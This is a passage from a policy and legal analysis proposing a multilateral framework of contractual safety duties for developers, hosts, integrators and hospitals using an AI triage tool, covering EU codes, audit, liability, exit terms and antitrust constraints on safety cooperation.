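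The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 of the Code, "Systemic risk responsibility allocation", covers who inside a developer oversees, manages, monitors and checks risk. The heading can mislead readers into thinking that it divides duties along the supply chain. On relations between companies, the Code recognises only that cooperation "may involve entering into agreements to share information", and it leaves the companies to write those agreements.

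An integrator can complain to the AI Office about a developer's documentation, although the Code is not a contract between the two. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes this complaint channel and the AI Office's new powers to fine developers and have models withdrawn. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is too early to say whether one integrator's complaint would get the same attention.

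### Two narrower commitments

A second EU code comes closer to a framework for several roles. It covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, with one section for providers of generative AI and another for deployers. CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports that about half of the signatories are small or recently established. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the providers' section, and Lufthansa and Lenovo signed the deployers' section. The code shows that companies with different roles will sign one instrument if it sets out the duties of each role. But labelling is a light duty with a legal deadline, and it would not help a patient whom the triage tool had ranked too low.

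The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers more serious dangers, but only developers take part. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its answers. The companies were still unsure what competition law allowed them to share. In September, OpenAI said it was also working with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Integrators and hospitals cannot enforce a statement of that kind.

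### Who may join and what each role owes

A small, invitation-only group can start quickly, and its members may trust one another enough to discuss unfixed weaknesses. Open membership brings in the hospitals that see the harm and is easier to defend under competition law. The framework can get most of the benefits of both by admitting any company that meets published criteria but sending sensitive details only to those who need them to make a repair.

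xAI's partial signature of the EU Code points to another choice. If companies could join for some duties only, more of them would join, but many would leave out the expensive ones. The framework could make incident reporting compulsory for every member and let members add testing duties later.

The duties could be general or specific. A single duty to "take appropriate safety measures" would be quick to agree on and slow to go out of date, but members might learn what it meant only when an arbitrator ruled on it after somebody had been hurt. A separate list of duties for each role would take longer to negotiate, but integrators would know what to build. A company with two roles would accept both lists. If an integrator retrains the model, it should take on the developer's duties for the part it changed, much as the EU Code limits a modifier's documentation duties to the modification.

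### Amending contracts that already exist

A framework can leave its members' existing contracts unchanged or, like the ISDA protocol, amend them when a company joins. Leaving them unchanged saves a legal review, but an old confidentiality clause could then forbid the hospital from sending a report that the framework requires. The hospital would have to breach either the contract or the framework.

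A narrow amendment to members' existing contracts is safer than a general one, which could have unexpected effects because AI contracts have no common wording. The narrow amendment would override old terms only on listed subjects, such as confidentiality, notice periods and retaliation, and would leave stricter safety terms in place. Many contracts can be changed only by a document signed by both sides, so each letter of accession should state that the company consents to the change in all its contracts with other members.

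### Enforcement and audit

If every member can enforce every duty, the developer no longer depends on the integrator to enforce them, but the developer could bring a weak claim against a rival to get its test results. Letting only the common body bring claims prevents this, but the body might do nothing when a large member is at fault. The framework could give the body the first chance to act and let affected members bring their own claims if it does not act within a set time.

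Arbitration suits members in different countries, because more than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention on enforcing foreign arbitration awards. The parties can also choose an arbitrator who understands software. Court rulings, however, are public, so other companies can learn from them what a vague term means, whereas the two arbitration cases under the Bangladesh Accord ended in private settlements. Publishing awards without names would provide some of that guidance. Members should still be able to ask a court for an urgent order, and patients, who never joined, keep their right to sue.

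Self-assessment is the cheapest form of audit, but the defence audits showed how unreliable it can be. An auditor picked and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, so the common body should choose the auditor. The body cannot visit everyone. If it picked 5% of hospitals at random each year, a hospital would have a 77% chance of avoiding an audit for five years (0.95⁵). It would do better to choose hospitals based on their records, for example by visiting one whose nurses confirm most urgency levels within two seconds.

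### Votes, liability and exit

Requiring unanimity for amendments protects members from costs they never accepted, but majority voting makes it easier to adapt the text when the technology changes. The threshold matters when a role has few members. In the earlier illustrative market, if the threshold in each role fell from 75% to two-thirds, a single host could no longer veto a change. Blocking one would take two hosts, two developers, seven integrators or 167 deployers. A technical committee could update details such as the report form without a full vote, unless enough members objected.

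Unlimited liability gives members the strongest reason to be careful, but a small integrator could not pay a large claim, and insurers want to know the most they might owe. A cap based on fees alone can be too low to matter. If a hospital pays €30,000 a year for the triage tool, a cap of one year's fees might not cover the cost of an investigation. The framework could set a minimum for the cap and apply the same cap along the whole chain, so that the integrator does not owe the hospital more than it can recover from its suppliers when the fault is in the model. These limits could apply only between members, since a contract cannot limit a patient's rights under product liability law.

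Companies will join a framework more readily if they can leave it, but a developer that could leave immediately might do so as soon as a serious fault came to light. A notice period can prevent this if the developer's duties about earlier incidents continue after it leaves. The Accord's brands instead committed for five years, a term that suits factory repairs better than software that may be obsolete within two years.

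### Companies outside the framework

Members could put the most pressure on companies to join by refusing to deal with non-members. This could leave hospitals without tools they need, and it carries the greatest risk under competition law. Members could instead write the reporting duty into their contracts with non-members, or make up for what non-members do not provide. For instance, an integrator that used a non-member's model would have to run the tests that a member would have run for it.

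The framework's drafters must also decide who receives warnings. They could make the symptom and the temporary remedy public, and offer the test cases and the right to question the developer as a benefit of membership.

### An illustrative term sheet

The terms below are invented for the triage example. They show one set of choices, and lawyers would have to adapt them to each country's law.

| Subject | Term |
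|---|---|
| Members | Any developer, host, integrator or deployer of an AI triage tool that accepts the duties of its role; patients' organisations, without duties |
| Developer | Lists known failures; answers an integrator's safety questions within three working days |
| Host | States which model version is running; keeps the previous one available for 90 days |
| Integrator | Blocks any urgency level that no nurse has confirmed; tests each new version on a fixed set of invented patients |
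| Hospital | Has a nurse review every suggestion; reports injuries and repeated errors to the common body within 24 hours |
| Joining | A signed letter, which overrides conflicting terms on confidentiality, notice and retaliation in contracts between members |
| Enforcement | The common body; after 60 days, any affected member; arbitration, with courts for urgent orders |
| Audit | An auditor chosen by the common body; integrators every two years, hospitals when their records look wrong |
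| Amendment | Two-thirds of each role; a technical committee for forms and test patients |
| Liability between members | Up to €1 million or a year's fees, whichever is higher; no cap for hiding an incident |
| Exit | Six months' notice; duties about earlier incidents continue |
| Outsiders | May report faults and read urgent warnings; each member decides alone whether to deal with them |

### What competition law allows

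The last term in the table is there because of competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, almost automatically. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which compares an agreement's harms to competition with its benefits to competition. A contract between a developer and a host usually raises little concern if the two do not compete. A multilateral framework is riskier because it puts rival developers, hosts and integrators into the same agreement.

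**Joint refusal to supply.** In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner alleged that an industry association had denied the burner its seal of approval after subjective tests influenced by competitors. Gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner. The US Supreme Court let the case go ahead. An integrator could make a similar complaint if its triage tool failed the framework's test and every host cut it off, especially if a rival integrator had helped design the test.

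When companies agree on shared safety limits, a good motive does not excuse a restraint on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. An agreement not to release a more capable model before a certain date removes competition. A minimum test for triage tools is easier to defend, because companies can still compete to exceed it.

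**Exchange of information.** Exchanging information through a neutral body can still harm competition. The American Action Forum describes the US government's case against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers and allegedly helped them raise prices and cut output. Agri Stats settled the case. A hub that published monthly counts of the hospitals using each triage tool would likewise show rivals one another's sales, but a list of faults by model version would not.

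On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' support for slowing AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the complaint rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that this reduces what subscribers get for their money. They accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

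Antitrust plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since rivals may hold the same opinion without one. A signed framework would prove the agreement, so its members' defence would depend on what the terms restrict.

Amodei's essay had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for one. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third cited the engineers' case and doubted that courts may weigh safety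 against harm to competition at all. Slowing or coordinating releases is much harder to justify than sharing reports about chest pain.

Supporters of clearer protection argue that uncertainty alone deters cautious companies from cooperating. Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the authorities for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, and the administration later described their request as "moat-digging".

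A framework for triage tools does not need an antitrust exemption, but its drafters have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, as the law firm Wiley notes in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They took comments on a replacement until May 2026 and were still working on it in July. In the meantime, the companies can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned agreement. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests.

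European law has a similar ban. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a common standard is normally harmless if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access is on fair terms. A binding framework does not meet the condition of voluntary compliance, so it would need its own legal assessment.

The table sets out safer versions of the terms most likely to cause trouble.

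| Term | Main concern | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Members share incident reports | Reports reveal prices, sales or launch plans | The common body removes commercial details |
| Every tool must pass one test | Rivals design the test to exclude a competitor | Independent experts publish objective criteria, accept equivalent evidence and hear appeals |
| Members cut off a tool that fails | Joint refusal to supply | The common body publishes the result and each member decides for itself |
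| Members delay more capable models | Less competition to innovate | Leave the decision to each company or to legislation |
| Members agree how to pass on the cost of testing | Price-fixing | Each company sets its own prices |

These safeguards weaken the pressure on integrators to fix unsafe tools. In Bangladesh, an unsafe factory risked losing many customers at once, while an AI integrator that failed a test might find one host willing to keep supplying it. Publishing the result restores some of the pressure, because a hospital would have to explain why it had bought a tool that failed. If a tool is so dangerous that it must be withdrawn everywhere immediately, the members should report it to a public authority, which can order the withdrawal without an agreement between competitors.

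### How a framework could fail

Members may agree on standards so weak that they change nothing or make matters worse. An integrator that used to test on 10,000 invented patients might stop at 500 if that earned the same certificate. In the simple model by Laufer and colleagues, a minimum backfires only when it is below the level companies would reach without it. Members should therefore survey current practice before they set a minimum. They could also publish each tool's score instead of a pass mark, so that hospitals could reward integrators that did more.

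Large developers could dominate the framework because they have the most staff to send to meetings. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes, which lost by four votes. The US Supreme Court refused to exempt this recruitment from competition law. Requiring a separate majority for each role in the supply chain, and giving each group of companies one vote, would make the tactic harder. Independent experts could write the technical text, as they did for the EU Code. Some developers might refuse to join under these rules, and if the developer of the model in the triage tool stayed out, the framework would have little to offer the hospital.

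Small firms could find the costs too high. Suppose the common body spends €600,000 a year. An equal split among 527 members would cost each about €1,140, which is trivial for a developer but not for a small clinic. If the seven developers and hosts paid 75%, the integrators 20% and the deployers 5%, the clinic would pay €60, an integrator €6,000, and a developer or host about €64,000. The larger companies may recover some of this through their prices. Staff time will often cost more than the fee, so small members' duties have to be lighter too. The EU Code lets smaller developers give less detail in their model reports, and a clinic could similarly send a monthly list that the triage tool compiles.

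Finally, amendments may stall even without a veto, because busy members do not vote. The EU Code's safety chapter recommends regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. A framework could count only the votes cast and give each technical annex an expiry date, after which the committee's latest draft would apply until members chose something else. This would give the committee considerable power, but a member that had ignored two years of notices would have little ground for complaint.
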